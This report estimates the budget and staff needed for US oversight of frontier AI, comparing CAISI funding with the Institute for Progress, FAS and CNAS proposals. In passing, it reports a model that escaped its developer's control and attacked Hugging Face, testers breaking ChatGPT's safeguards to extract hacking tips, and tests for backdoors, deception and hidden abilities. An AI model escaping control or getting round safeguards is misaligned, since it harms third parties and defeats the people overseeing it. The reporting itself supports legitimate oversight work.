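# Estimates of the Budget and Staff Needed to Oversee Frontier AI

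## What is being costed, and what the United States spends now

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and laws usually define them by the amount of computation used to train them. A few companies build them. Several governments now run offices that examine these models for dangers such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and legislators must decide how large those offices should be. In the United States, this work falls mainly to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small unit of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department.

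Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, sponsored a bill that would write CAISI into law and authorize $20 million a year for it. On June 25, 2026, he told the House science committee that this was "insufficient" and proposed $100 million. He then withdrew the proposal, conceding that it was "not possible right now to know exactly how much money is required", according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). He also moved to strike a cap on the number of technical experts the centre could hire, but withdrew that amendment too, acknowledging that the right number was not yet clear.

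Members of both parties wanted a larger figure but had no agreed way to work one out. The committee's Republican chairman favoured a higher figure, and its senior Democrat said she would have supported the $100 million, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*.

### The five oversight functions

Part of the difficulty is that "oversight" covers at least five jobs, which call for different people and different legal powers.

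One job is tracking progress, which means knowing what the leading models can do and how quickly rivals are catching up. CAISI did this in April 2026, when it evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, and again after June, when it assessed GLM-5.2, a model that the Chinese company Z.ai had released for anyone to download. Both evaluations appear in NIST's list of the centre's work. A fair amount of the material needed for this job is public, so a few good analysts with enough computing time can do much of the work.

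Testing a model means probing it to learn what harm it could do and whether its safeguards hold. In July 2026 CAISI and its British counterpart, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. They found that its safeguards "did not prevent it from attempting cyber exploit development". Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, quoted that finding in a letter to the Commerce Secretary. The same test runs can serve both jobs, but a tester of dangerous capabilities also needs specialists in hacking, biology or chemistry, and must keep hiring them as the models improve.

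Oversight also includes checking companies' claims, such as that a developer's safeguards work or that it followed its own safety policy. News Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a repost of a New York Times report, describes a small example in which a UK AISI team broke through the safeguards on OpenAI's newest ChatGPT and got hacking tips out of it in about six hours. Outsiders can test safeguards this way by attacking the product, but an overseer needs access to records and staff to check how a company trained a model or who inside the company can copy it.

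Governments have hardly begun this third job. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) argues that safety claims still rely entirely on tests that companies run themselves or on vendors that companies choose. That is largely true, although the documentation that OpenAI and Anthropic published with their recent models lists several vulnerabilities that UK AISI found, as Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* points out. In September 2026 President Trump asked the leading companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact, and by November, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), the administration had not said how it would monitor them.

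Enforcing rules is another kind of work, done by lawyers and investigators with legal powers. The clearest American case so far is the Commerce Department's use of export controls in 2026 to block two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable. CAISI seems to have tested one of the models days beforehand, but Transformer reports that CAISI had only a peripheral part in the decision.

The last job is responding to emergencies. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had escaped its control and carried out a cyberattack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI tools. An overseer with this duty would need people who could drop their other work, find out what had happened and warn anyone else at risk. CAISI has published recommended practices for incident readiness and response, which is useful and costs much less than keeping a response team.

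Of the five jobs, CAISI today mainly does the tracking and the testing. NIST's *Careers at CAISSI* (the extra S comes from a recent change of name) describes six teams. Five measure or probe AI systems, covering agent security, real-world applications, chemistry and biology, cyber capabilities, and the general frontier. The sixth manages partnerships and writes guidelines. No team handles enforcement or emergencies. Scaling up CAISI's present budget therefore can't show what all five jobs would cost, since that budget contains almost no information about the cost of two or three of them. Someone who thinks $20 million is ample and someone who thinks $100 million is too little may both be right, because they may be picturing agencies that do different jobs.

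### What "credible" could mean

"Credible" oversight also needs a definition before anyone can estimate its cost. A reasonable minimum is that the overseer can reach its own view of a model in time to affect a decision, without depending on the developer for the answer. Each part of this definition affects the budget.

Assessing a model takes more labour than it may appear to. The Institute for Progress, a think tank that has published the most detailed costing of CAISI, explains why running a standard test and recording the score is not enough. A model's performance depends on its scaffolding, the software that lets it use tools and work through a task in steps, so testers have to try various arrangements before they know what the model can do. They then have to read hundreds of pages of the model's written reasoning, because they cannot tell from the score whether a model passed by brute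 force or failed because the question was faulty.

Officials may have to make decisions very soon after a model is released. When Anthropic released Claude Mythos, which was far better than earlier models at carrying out large cyberattacks on its own, the White House hastily assembled a task force, and the Treasury and the Federal Reserve called bank chiefs to an impromptu meeting. The Institute for Progress reports that weeks later, the agency that defends the country's critical infrastructure still had no access to the model. Staff recruited after such a release come too late to help with it, so an overseer has to pay for people before it knows what it will need them for, and that spending is awkward to defend in a budget hearing.

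More funding cannot easily make CAISI independent of the companies whose models it tests. Anyone can download an open-weight model such as GLM-5.2 and run it on their own machines, but testing a closed model requires the developer's cooperation. CAISI gets that cooperation through what NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes as voluntary agreements, which a company could decline to renew. Doubling CAISI's budget would not change that, although a larger and more skilled staff might make companies more willing to cooperate. No one in the federal government or the companies currently has a legal duty to act on CAISI's findings, and a larger budget would not create one.

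### Headcount and budget terms

Estimates of the cost of overseeing frontier AI use a few terms that are easy to confuse, and confusing them can change a figure by a factor of two or more.

A full-time equivalent (FTE) is one person working full time for a year, while a position is a post that an agency has permission to fill. In its *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission*, NIST requested an extra $16.053 million to expand CAISI, with 34 new positions. Because recruitment takes time, NIST assumed that a quarter of the working time in those posts would go unfilled in the first year, so it counted the 34 positions as 25 FTEs.

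The cost per person in the same request depends on which costs are included. Salaries for the 25 FTEs come to $3.7 million, or about $148,000 each. Benefits add $1.4 million, bringing the figure to roughly $203,000. The remaining $11 million, more than two-thirds of the request, would go to research contracts, outside services, equipment, utilities and smaller items. Dividing the full $16 million by 25 gives $642,000 per FTE. All three figures are correct, but a comparison between agencies is valid only if it uses the same measure for each.

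Most staffing estimates use the all-in cost of an employee, which is salary plus benefits, space, administration and the other costs of employing one person for a year. The Institute for Progress puts this at about 1.8 times salary, a ratio it derived from NIST's accounts after leaving out research contracts, grants and contracted services. At that ratio, a salary of $195,200, the top of the ordinary federal scale in Washington in 2025, implies an all-in cost of about $350,000. Multiplying headcount by salary alone gives little more than half the cost of the staff and leaves out computing.

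Setup costs are one-off, while operating costs recur every year. The standard example of a setup cost is a secure computing facility. CAISI's remit is to lead unclassified evaluations, so if Congress wanted it to test models against classified information on a large scale, somebody would first have to build or lend the rooms and machines. Some labour is also a setup cost. The think tank expects that test suites, once built, could run for many years before needing major updates, so engineers could later move to other work, though this may be optimistic given how quickly models have outgrown tests in the past. An annual figure will be too low for the first year if it leaves out setup costs, or too high by the fourth if it includes them.

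The last distinction is between an authorization and an appropriation. An authorization is a law that sets up a programme and states how much may be spent on it, while an appropriation is a law that provides the money. The $20 million in Obernolte's bill is an authorization, and so was the $100 million that he proposed instead. Passing the bill would not give CAISI any more money to spend unless Congress also appropriated it.

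### CAISI's budget and staff

For fiscal 2026, which ended on September 30, 2026, Congress appropriated up to $10 million for CAISI, the same amount FedScoop gives for each of the previous two years. The centre also had a $10 million loan for fiscal 2025 and 2026 from the Technology Modernization Fund, which finances technology projects at federal agencies. Spread evenly, the loan added about $5 million a year, bringing the 2026 total to about $15 million. The best available figure for CAISI's staff, about 30, is inferred from two news reports. Transformer reported in July 2026 that UK AISI had more than three times CAISI's staff, and News Times had put UK AISI at roughly 100 employees in May. If Transformer used a higher count for UK AISI, the figure for CAISI would be correspondingly higher. NIST's careers page, updated at the end of September, describes the teams as small and shows none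 of them hiring, but gives no total.

Press accounts of CAISI's funding differ mostly in whether they count the loan. ABC News leaves it out and puts CAISI's budget at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British budget. Transformer includes it and says that the British institute has almost six times CAISI's funding. Both ratios imply a British budget of between $80 million and $90 million. NIST's request for 2027 uses a base of $11 million for CAISI. The $15 million figure is for a year that has ended, and the loan that made up a third of it was for that year and the one before.

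A much larger figure, $55 million, is also cited. It covers all of NIST's AI research, though readers could easily mistake it for CAISI's budget. The statement accompanying the spending law, as quoted in Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations*, provides "no less than" $55 million for that research and "up to" $10 million for CAISI. The letter in Americans for Responsible Innovation's *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026) gives both sums and makes clear that the smaller is part of the larger. Likewise, the 93 positions listed under "Artificial Intelligence" for 2026 in NIST's budget tables cover all of the institute's AI work.

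The centre's name changes also make the record harder to search. The Biden administration founded it in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. By October 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), the name that appears in Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). Obernolte's bill would rename it the Center for AI Security and Innovation, restoring the initials CAISI. All these names refer to one office with one budget. This report calls it CAISI throughout, as most of the published estimates do.

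At the salaries NIST plans for its new posts, and with the 1.8 multiplier, the inferred staff of 30 would cost about $8 million a year all-in. At the think tank's higher salary, they would cost $10.5 million. Staff alone would therefore use most or all of the $10 million appropriation, leaving little for computing or outside specialists unless the money comes from elsewhere.

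## The Institute for Progress estimate: $26 million or $84 million a year

In May 2026 the Institute for Progress estimated the cost of the work that the Trump administration had already given CAISI. It concluded that the centre, which then had roughly $15 million, would need at least $84 million a year to do all of it, and that $26 million would pay for a reduced version. These are the easiest published US figures to check, because most of the inputs are public and anyone can recalculate the total from them.

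### From a list of tasks to a staff

Most of the tasks come from the U.S. government's *2025 AI Action Plan*, and the rest from Commerce Secretary Lutnick's announcement renaming the centre. According to NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI*, the plan gave CAISI seventeen tasks. CAISI is to test whether frontier models can help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. It is to look for backdoors (hidden weaknesses that outsiders could exploit) in foreign models and measure how closely Chinese models follow Communist Party talking points. It is also to write guidelines that other agencies can use for their own evaluations, hold meetings for researchers at least twice a year, and help DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, find ways to understand and control AI systems. As the think tank notes, the plan recommends this work but does not legally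 require it.

The think tank sorted the tasks into four workstreams: bringing AI experts into government, developing tests and standards, monitoring the field and running the tests, and sharing the results with industry and foreign governments. It then estimated how many people each workstream needed and multiplied by a cost per person. To estimate the staff numbers, it spoke to members of leading AI evaluation organisations and compared its figures with staffing at similar bodies, such as UK AISI.

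So the staff numbers are based on informed judgement, since nobody has a formula for how many people it takes to find out whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon. People who already do such work are best placed to guess, though they may also be inclined to think it needs more staff.

### What each version could do

With $26 million, the "limited" CAISI could run its core tests on new American and foreign models, covering weapons, cyberattacks, propaganda and backdoors. It could write baseline standards, do some basic research on how other countries are adopting AI, hold the two meetings a year, and send a small team to the international bodies that write technical standards.

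With $26 million a year, it would have no capacity to work with DARPA or run the hackathons that the administration wants. It would have little involvement in a planned information-sharing centre, through which banks, utilities and similar companies would report AI-enabled attacks so that others could protect themselves. It also could not get procedures for AI incidents into industry standards or take the initiative in helping companies guard their technology against theft. The administration asked for most of this work in the Action Plan, so a $26 million budget would not cover everything the plan requests.

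The "equipped" CAISI, at $84 million, could do all of it. It would run a much wider set of tests more often, work with the intelligence agencies on what to collect about foreign AI projects, and help set up the information-sharing centre and analyse incoming reports. The think tank also says CAISI's standards teams would be large enough "to ensure American dominance", although staffing alone cannot guarantee that.

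For model testing, the two versions differ in how many tests CAISI could run and how often. The think tank describes that difference only in general terms, so a legislator can't tell from the estimate how many more models CAISI could test with the extra $58 million, or how much more thoroughly it could test each one.

### Rebuilding the $84 million

The calculation uses the same all-in cost for every person, $351,360, which is the $195,200 salary times 1.8. The think tank published a cost for each workstream, and dividing each by $351,360 gives almost exactly a whole number of people: 10, 70, 39 and 29, or 148 in all.

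Three months later, *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026), a report from the same think tank, gave the total headcount as 184. That leaves 36 people for leadership, operations, briefing and other support. The think tank then adds 10% for other overhead, which brings the base to $71.1 million. It allows a further 10% of that base for contracts and grants and 8% for computing.

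| Item | How it is reached | Cost ($ million) | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bring AI expertise into government | Published cost | 3.5 | 10 |
| Develop tests and standards | Published cost | 24.6 | 70 |
| Monitor the field and run tests | Published cost | 13.7 | 39 |
| Share findings, work with industry and abroad | Published cost | 10.2 | 29 |
| Leadership and support | 184 staff less 148, at $351,360 each | 12.6 | 36 |
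| Other overhead | 10% of staff costs | 6.5 | – |
| Contracts and grants | 10% of $71.1 million | 7.1 | – |
| Computing | 8% of $71.1 million | 5.7 | – |
| **Total** | | **83.9** | **184** |

Only the total headcount of 184 comes from the think tank. The staff numbers in the separate rows and the cost of the support staff are inferred from the published costs. The total cost is within $100,000 of the published figure, so the reconstruction is very probably right.

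The think tank says it assumed between six and ten technical staff for each support worker. With 148 people in the workstreams, that would mean 15 to 25 support staff, but the total implies 36. The extra people may be leaders and staff who brief officials, whom the think tank lists alongside support staff. If they were included by mistake, removing them would save between $5 million and $10 million.

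The $84 million works out to about $456,000 for each of the 184 people. At that rate, CAISI's $15 million in fiscal 2026 would have paid for 33 people. It seems to have had about 30, which is some evidence that the cost per person is realistic. The same rate implies a staff of 57 for the limited $26 million version, nearly twice as many as CAISI seems to have had.

### Pay, overhead and computing

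The think tank concedes that a single pay rate is too high for administrators and too low for senior technical staff. These two errors may roughly cancel out. It says that to compete with industry, CAISI would have to pay senior researchers and team leaders more than the top of the ordinary federal scale. That requires special hiring authority, which is legal permission to hire faster or pay more than normal civil-service rules allow.

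It is harder to say whether the average salary is right. NIST planned to pay about $148,000 on average in the new posts it requested for 2027. At that salary, with everything else unchanged, the $84 million estimate falls to about $64 million. Each $10,000 change in the average salary changes the total by $4.3 million. But the $64 million estimate is of little use if the people CAISI needs won't work for $148,000.

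The estimate may also count some overhead twice. The 1.8 multiplier already covers administration and space, but the think tank adds another 10% for "other overhead costs" without saying what they are. Dropping that 10% would reduce the total to about $76 million.

The estimate for other non-staff items looks low. Salaries alone make up 43% of the budget in the think tank's model, but 23% in NIST's request to expand CAISI, where much more of the money goes to contracts, outside services and equipment. Some of that equipment may be a setup cost, so the gap could narrow in later years. The think tank calls its figure "on par with peer organizations" and notes that UK AISI also has a budget of about $84 million. But UK AISI had only about 100 employees in May, so it was spending nearly twice as much per person. If the UK's spending per person is the right guide, the think tank's proposed staff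 of 184 would need considerably more than $84 million.

Computing is the item most likely to be too low. Eight per cent comes to $5.7 million a year in the equipped version and about $1.8 million in the limited one. In August the Institute for Progress priced a rack-scale AI system, a cabinet of chips that work together as one machine, at more than $3 million. That system was for testing devices that could verify how a data centre is being used, but the hardware is of the same kind. CAISI's annual computing budget would buy one such rack in the equipped version and none in the limited one.

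CAISI could rent machines instead of buying them, and a developer that wants its closed model tested may provide the computing itself. CAISI would have to find its own machines for open-weight models, including the Chinese ones that the administration particularly wants it to examine, and for any work it did not want a developer to watch. The 8% is also a share of staff costs, but the need for computing depends on how many models come out and how long each test runs. As testers set models longer tasks and try each task with several arrangements of tools, computing costs rise even if the staff does not grow.

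Still, a moderate error in the computing budget would not change the total much. Doubling that budget would bring the total to about $90 million, and quadrupling it would bring the total to $101 million. Only a roughly tenfold increase, to $57 million, would change the estimate substantially, raising the total to about $135 million.

### Work outside the estimate

The $84 million estimate includes no money for enforcement, because the administration gave CAISI no rules to enforce. Under the Action Plan, the centre tests, advises, convenes and writes voluntary guidance. The estimate covers no lawyers or investigators, and no inspectors to check whether a developer followed its own safety policy. It covers some emergency preparation, namely better standards for handling incidents and help with the information-sharing centre, but no on-call team.

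The $84 million covers two of the five oversight functions, tracking and testing, and contributes a little to emergency response. It also pays for work that few people would call oversight, such as promoting American positions in standards bodies. The 29 people who would share findings and work with industry and foreign governments account for about $13 million, including their share of overhead, contracts and computing. An overseer with no diplomatic duties could probably manage with fewer of these staff.

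Other agencies would bear some of the cost. The Institute for Progress expects CAISI to develop tests for chemical, biological and nuclear dangers with the departments of Energy and Homeland Security, which would reduce the staff CAISI needs. That is sensible, since those departments already employ the specialists, but the $84 million does not include the cost of their time. The estimate also has no separate line for building a secure computing facility.

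The think tank also deliberately kept the staff numbers low. It says many more people could usefully work on tests for backdoors and for resistance to attack, which are open research problems, but it limited their number because much of this work can happen outside government. It assigned few people to testing general capabilities because industry "already excels" at that. This is reasonable if the aim is to save money, but less so if the overseer is meant to reach its own view of a model, since companies have the most to gain from flattering results on general capability. The think tank notes that it would still be useful for CAISI to run such tests as an independent evaluator.

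### How long a test lasts

Of the 148 people in the four workstreams, 70 would build tests and standards. Many of them would later move to other work, such as running the tests, but this plan depends on the tests lasting for many years, as the think tank expects.

Recent experience gives reason to doubt this. OpenAI, for example, has abandoned SWE-bench Verified, a well-known test of coding ability. The think tank's own August report includes a measure of how quickly models outgrow such tests, from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR measures the difficulty of a software task by how long it would take a person, and the length of task that leading models can complete has been doubling about every seven months. At that rate it grows elevenfold in two years and about 35-fold in three. Suppose CAISI built a set of hacking problems, the hardest of which would take a skilled person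 a day. If hacking ability grew at the same pace, two years later someone would have to write problems that took a skilled person eleven days, just to keep the test equally hard for models.

Some tests should last longer. A test of whether a Chinese model repeats party propaganda stays useful as the model becomes more capable. The software for running tests and recording results can be reused when the questions change. A test of a dangerous ability is still useful even when every new model passes it, because officials then know that the danger exists. But they can no longer learn from it which model is the most dangerous, or how much worse the latest one is than the last. Cyber tests seem the most exposed to this problem, and a jump in cyber ability prompted the May estimate. The administration seems to have expected upkeep, since CAISI and its partners are to "build, maintain, and update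 as necessary" their national security tests.

If tests stayed useful for less time, the $84 million would not rise at first, because it already covers all 70 posts. The cost would rise later, when CAISI could not move those people to other work as planned. If it had planned to move half of them to running tests and had to hire 35 other people instead, it would spend another $16 million a year, for a total of about $100 million.

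### The $850 million comparison

The think tank argues that $84 million is a small sum by comparing it with, among other things, the price of one F-35 fighter and a little under an hour of the Department of War's budget. It also says the United States would spend $850 million a year on its AI testing centre if it devoted the same fraction of total government spending to it as the UK does to its own.

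Official figures do not support this. The British science department, DSIT, allotted UK AISI £66 million for 2025–26 and plans £60 million a year after that. The planned £60 million is about 0.0041% of the £1,449 billion in total public spending that the OBR, the UK's official fiscal forecaster, expects in 2026–27. The U.S. Treasury's *Monthly Treasury Statement* (2026) for July gives estimated federal spending of $7.54 trillion in fiscal 2026 and $8.09 trillion in fiscal 2027. Applying the British share to those totals gives $312 million and $335 million.

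Other choices of year make little difference. Federal spending in fiscal 2025 was $7.01 trillion, according to the U.S. Treasury (2025), which gives $290 million. Using the older and larger British budget of £66 million with the highest American total gives $369 million. The estimate for fiscal 2026 also looks sound. The Fiscal Times' *Deficit Hits $2 Trillion in Fiscal Year 2026* (2026) reports Congressional Budget Office figures of $6.8 trillion for the first eleven months, a pace that would bring the full year to about $7.4 trillion.

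The think tank more likely reached $850 million by dividing by only part of British spending than by adding state and local spending to the American total. A British total of around £550 billion, well under half the real one, would produce roughly the published number. The real British total includes local government, while the American one leaves out the states and cities, so adding them would raise the result. But to bring it to $850 million, state and local governments would have to spend about $13 trillion on top of the federal budget, far more than they do.

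The corrected figure is still nearly four times the $84 million, so the think tank is right that the UK spends more for its size. It is less clear why that should guide an American budget. The two countries are testing much the same models, and a larger government does not need more time to test a model. For a legislator, the British institute's actual budget is a better guide to what the work costs than its share of public spending.

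### Finding the money, and the August 2026 update

Raising CAISI's funding from $15 million to $84 million a year would take another $69 million annually. The think tank would like Congress to appropriate the money, but it also points to NIST's main research account, which holds about $1.1 billion, roughly 70% of it flexible. The increase would take about 9% of the flexible part away from other NIST laboratories. A Commerce Department fund for one-off expenses could help with setup costs but is poorly suited to paying salaries every year. In the think tank's view, borrowing staff from other agencies would not be enough even for the limited version.

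Fist and colleagues returned to the figure on August 6, in a report on AI systems that increasingly do AI research themselves. They repeat the recommendation of 184 staff and $84 million, and mention that another think tank, the America First Policy Institute, had proposed between $50 million and $100 million. They now call the recommendation "a minimum bar" because managing a response to automated AI research "would likely require substantially greater capacity and resources", but they do not say how much greater.

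They do add to the list of duties. CAISI would place its own staff inside the frontier companies, organise a group of outside evaluators, advise on export controls, and pay companies directly for safety and security work, for instance by subsidising computing for the teams that try to make models behave as intended. Placing three people at each of the seven leading American companies they name would cost only about $10 million a year at the May estimate's rate, but the subsidies have no obvious upper limit. They argue that CAISI's size matters less than giving it a direct line to a senior White House or cabinet-level official, a change that would cost almost nothing.

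## Estimates by the Federation of American Scientists and the Center for a New American Security

The Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a policy research group, proposed giving CAISI a direct line to the White House before the Institute for Progress did. In *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, published in June 2025, FAS called for a much larger centre, "CAISI+", whose director would be the President's principal adviser on AI risks. FAS estimated that the centre would cost $155 million to $275 million to set up and another $67 million to $155 million a year to run. In November 2025 the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank that works mainly on defence, estimated that CAISI needed $59.2 million a year.

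### The CAISI+ plan

CAISI+ would have three divisions. One would test models for dangerous abilities and for behaviour such as deception. Another would handle emergencies, and the director could put warnings in the President's Daily Brief and call urgent meetings of National Security Council committees. The third would conduct and fund research on making AI systems reliable and keeping them under control. The plan includes no enforcement, although FAS asked the White House to study whether the centre would need powers to subpoena records or demand access to models.

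The centre would employ 80 to 150 technical staff. Technical research, which includes most model testing, would take 40–60% of all staff. Security operations, which includes attacking models to find their weaknesses, would take 25–35%. Policy and strategy would take 10–15%, and support work such as law, procurement and administration would take 15–20%. The midpoints of these ranges add up to 110%, so the ranges look more like rules of thumb than estimates based on a count of tasks.

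All these figures are for the version FAS calls "recommended". FAS also had a minimal version in mind, which would still need far more than the $10 million a year CAISI was getting.

The plan came out of a fellowship, which *Policy Ideas for a Safer AI Future* (Stephenson, Langevin and Gerhardt, 2025) describes as a six-month, part-time programme, run with the Aspen Institute, that helps people turn their policy ideas into practice. A part-time fellow is unlikely to have had builders' quotes or an agency's accounts to work from, though the figures could still be right. FAS calls them "initial mainline estimates". It compares them with other budgets, such as UK AISI's first £100 million and the $200 million to $300 million a year that it costs to run the supercomputing centre at Oak Ridge, but does not derive them from those budgets.

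### What the setup money buys

Most of the setup cost seems to be for a secure computing facility. A model's weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone with a copy can run the model. Some tests need the weights, such as those that examine a model's inner workings or measure what it can do after testers remove its safeguards. A government machine that held the leading models' weights would be an obvious target for foreign spies, as would the classified material that some tests use, such as data on nuclear weapons design.

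FAS therefore wants a facility that has no connection to outside networks and meets "Security Level 5", a standard from the research institute RAND meant to protect against attacks by states. FAS cites consultants who say that no existing data centre or AI company is secure enough. CAISI+ would own only this facility and would run less sensitive tests on the Energy Department's computers. *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, by another think tank, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), adds in its summary that the Energy and Defense departments would supply rooms and machines for top-secret work that the Commerce Department cannot originate.

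The chips would be a small part of the cost. FAS suggests that 128 to 512 of them would be enough, whereas Meta used 16,000 to train one of its models in 2024. A typical rack-scale system holds 72 chips, so 512 chips would fill eight racks. At the Institute for Progress's price of a little over $3 million a rack, those would cost roughly $25 million, against a setup cost of at least $155 million. The rest would presumably go on the building, its defences, and the research that FAS says is still necessary to reach Level 5. This makes the setup range the least certain figure in the plan, since there is no past cost for such a building to base it on.

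There is also a real chance that the facility would be underused, because developers would have to hand over their model weights and CAISI's agreements with them are voluntary. The facility is therefore worth its price only for closed models whose developers agree to share them, and for tests that use secret data. Testing closed models on the developer's own machines is cheaper, but the developer can then watch the tests.

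Under the FAS plan, CAISI could at first borrow classified computers from the Energy Department's laboratories, and construction would begin 12 to 18 months in. Congress could reasonably fund the testers and postpone the building until it knew whether companies would share their model weights.

FAS recommends that Congress authorize the centre for five years. If full running costs applied from the first year, the five-year total, including setup, would be between $490 million and $1.05 billion. That averages $98 million to $210 million a year, about 40% more than the annual running costs alone.

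### The cost per technical employee

The Institute for Progress (IFP) allows about $350,000 a year per person. Dividing the CAISI+ budget by its technical staff gives well over twice as much. The table pairs the lowest budget with the smallest staff and the highest budget with the largest. The total staff is inferred by scaling down the midpoints of FAS's staff shares to add up to 100%, which would make about 73% of staff technical.

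| | Low end | High end |
|---|---|---|
| Annual budget | $67 million | $155 million |
| Technical staff | 80 | 150 |
| Budget per technical employee | $838,000 | $1,033,000 |
| All staff (inferred) | 110 | 206 |
| Cost of all staff at $351,360 each | $39 million | $72 million |
| Left for everything else | $28 million | $83 million |

Part of the gap arises because the $350,000 covers only one employee, while the CAISI+ figures also include the cost of computing, contracts and support staff, spread over the technical employees. Dividing the $84 million estimate in the same way among the 148 people in its four workstreams gives $568,000 each, which closes nearly half of the gap at the low end.

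Higher pay can't explain the rest. FAS wants to pay above the ordinary federal scale and offer retention bonuses. But if the whole budget went to staff, with the usual 1.8 multiplier for benefits and overhead, the average salary would be $338,000 at the low end and $418,000 at the high end, compared with $400,000 for the President of the United States.

The remaining difference must lie mostly in the last row of the table. Between 42% and 53% of the CAISI+ budget would go on things other than staff, compared with about 15% for computing, contracts and grants in the $84 million estimate. CAISI+ would run a secure facility and fund outside research.

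The cost per person also rises with the size of the centre, although a larger staff would normally lower it by spreading the fixed cost of the building over more people. The high-end estimate must therefore include more computing or more research grants per employee.

### What emergency response and research add

An emergency team need not be expensive. Keeping one desk staffed around the clock takes about five people, or $1.8 million a year at $351,360 each. Three such desks, perhaps for a hacking specialist, a biologist and someone to brief the National Security Council, would cost a little over $5 million a year. Giving the director access to the President would cost almost nothing. Spare capacity is harder to budget for, meaning testers who can drop their other work and computers that are free when they need them. FAS suggests drawing on a federal pilot program that would reserve computing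 power for emergencies, so the computing cost would fall under a different budget.

Research probably adds more. The scaled-down shares would place 50 to 94 people in technical research, but FAS groups model testing with work on understanding and controlling AI systems. If half of these people did research rather than testing, that half would cost about $9 million to $16 million a year, excluding computing and grants.

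Whether research funding belongs in an oversight budget is debatable. Nobody yet has a reliable test for whether a model is hiding its abilities, so someone has to do the research to develop one before testers can use it. A centre that did no research would also find it harder to attract good people. But not all the money has to go through CAISI. The AI Action Plan already has the centre working with DARPA and the National Science Foundation on the same problems, and those agencies have long experience of awarding research grants. A legislator who wanted a cheaper CAISI+ could start by cutting the grants and keep the testers.

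### The Center for a New American Security's $59.2 million

The CNAS figure is smaller and much easier to check. *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (Egan, Michaels and Withers, November 2025) recommends $59.2 million a year for CAISI and lists what the money would pay for.

| Item | Staff | Cost ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber experts | 10 | 3.42 |
| Biology experts | 10 | 3.42 |
| Experts on Chinese Communist Party influence in models | 10 | 3.42 |
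| Experts on risks from foreign adversaries | 5 | 1.71 |
| General evaluation and AI scientists | 20 | 6.84 |
| Information security specialists | 10 | 3.42 |
| Leadership | 5 | 1.71 |
| Liaison with companies, agencies and other countries | 10 | 3.42 |
| Operations and legal | 10 | 3.42 |
| Other | 10 | 3.42 |
| Contracts, grants, events and travel | – | 20.00 |
| Computing | – | 5.00 |
| **Total** | **100** | **59.20** |

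Egan and colleagues estimate that each person costs $342,000. They start from a salary of $190,000, just under the top of the ordinary federal scale, then add 30% for benefits and 50% for overhead. They take the 30% from Bureau of Labor Statistics data but give no source for the 50%. In NIST's request for 2027, benefits come to about 38% of salary. The cost per person is the most reliable part of the estimate, since using NIST's rate would add only $1.5 million to the total.

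The staff numbers are much less firm. All of them are multiples of five, and Egan and colleagues do not explain why CAISI needs as many experts on party propaganda as on biology, or what the ten "other" people would do. They also give no basis for the $20 million in contracts and grants or the $5 million for computing, which together make up 42% of the budget. They say the total budget is less than half a percent of what American investors spent on AI in 2024. It is actually about a twentieth of one percent, but neither percentage is much help in estimating what the work would cost.

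The staff numbers also account for nearly all of the difference between this estimate and the $84 million one. If CNAS had proposed 184 people, as the Institute for Progress did, and left the other $25 million unchanged, its total would have been $88 million. Both estimates start with roughly the highest ordinary federal salary and multiply it by 1.8, so their close agreement on everything except staff numbers is not independent confirmation. Only the Institute for Progress checked the 1.8 ratio against NIST's accounts.

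The CNAS and FAS estimates were also not produced entirely separately, since Egan and colleagues thank one of the 2025 FAS fellows for comments on drafts of their CNAS report. Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on their giving, paid for the report, though CNAS says it keeps sole control of its conclusions. Two of the report's three authors have worked in government, in Australia and New Zealand.

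The $59.2 million does not include money for a secure facility or an emergency team. Egan and colleagues want the country to prepare for AI emergencies, but they assign most of that work to other bodies and do not estimate its cost. One of these bodies would be a board to investigate AI incidents, with full-time members and the power to subpoena records. It would be modeled on the Cyber Safety Review Board, which had up to 20 part-time members and completed only three major investigations before the Trump administration dismissed its members in early 2025. Twenty full-time members at $342,000 each would cost $6.8 million a year, not counting any investigators the board hired.

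Egan and colleagues also found that CAISI may have to use part of its existing budget to repay a $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund. Agencies usually have to repay money from the fund in full over five years. By November 2025, NIST had received almost 60% of the loan and had repaid 20%, but Egan and colleagues could not establish which account the repayments came from. If they have to come from CAISI's $10 million appropriation, they would take an average of $2 million a year, enough to employ five or six people.

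Funding alone may not be enough to fill the posts. The best-paid job in NIST's AI evaluation budget for 2025 paid $164,000, while OpenAI was advertising a job on its own evaluation team at $200,000 to $370,000, plus shares. The $190,000 that CNAS budgets for is also below that range. Egan and colleagues suggest that CAISI could find some of its experts through a research centre that a contractor runs for the government.

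### A laboratory run by a contractor

FAS's *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda* proposes a federally funded research and development centre for the Commerce Department, in two possible sizes. The government pays for this kind of centre and sets its goals, while a university or non-profit organisation runs it and employs the staff. The best-known example is NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which the California Institute of Technology manages.

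The small version would have dozens of researchers and support staff and might cost "a few tens of millions of dollars per year". For the full version, FAS offers only a comparison with the Software Engineering Institute, a centre of the same kind that works mainly for the Pentagon and has about 700 staff and a budget of about $130 million.

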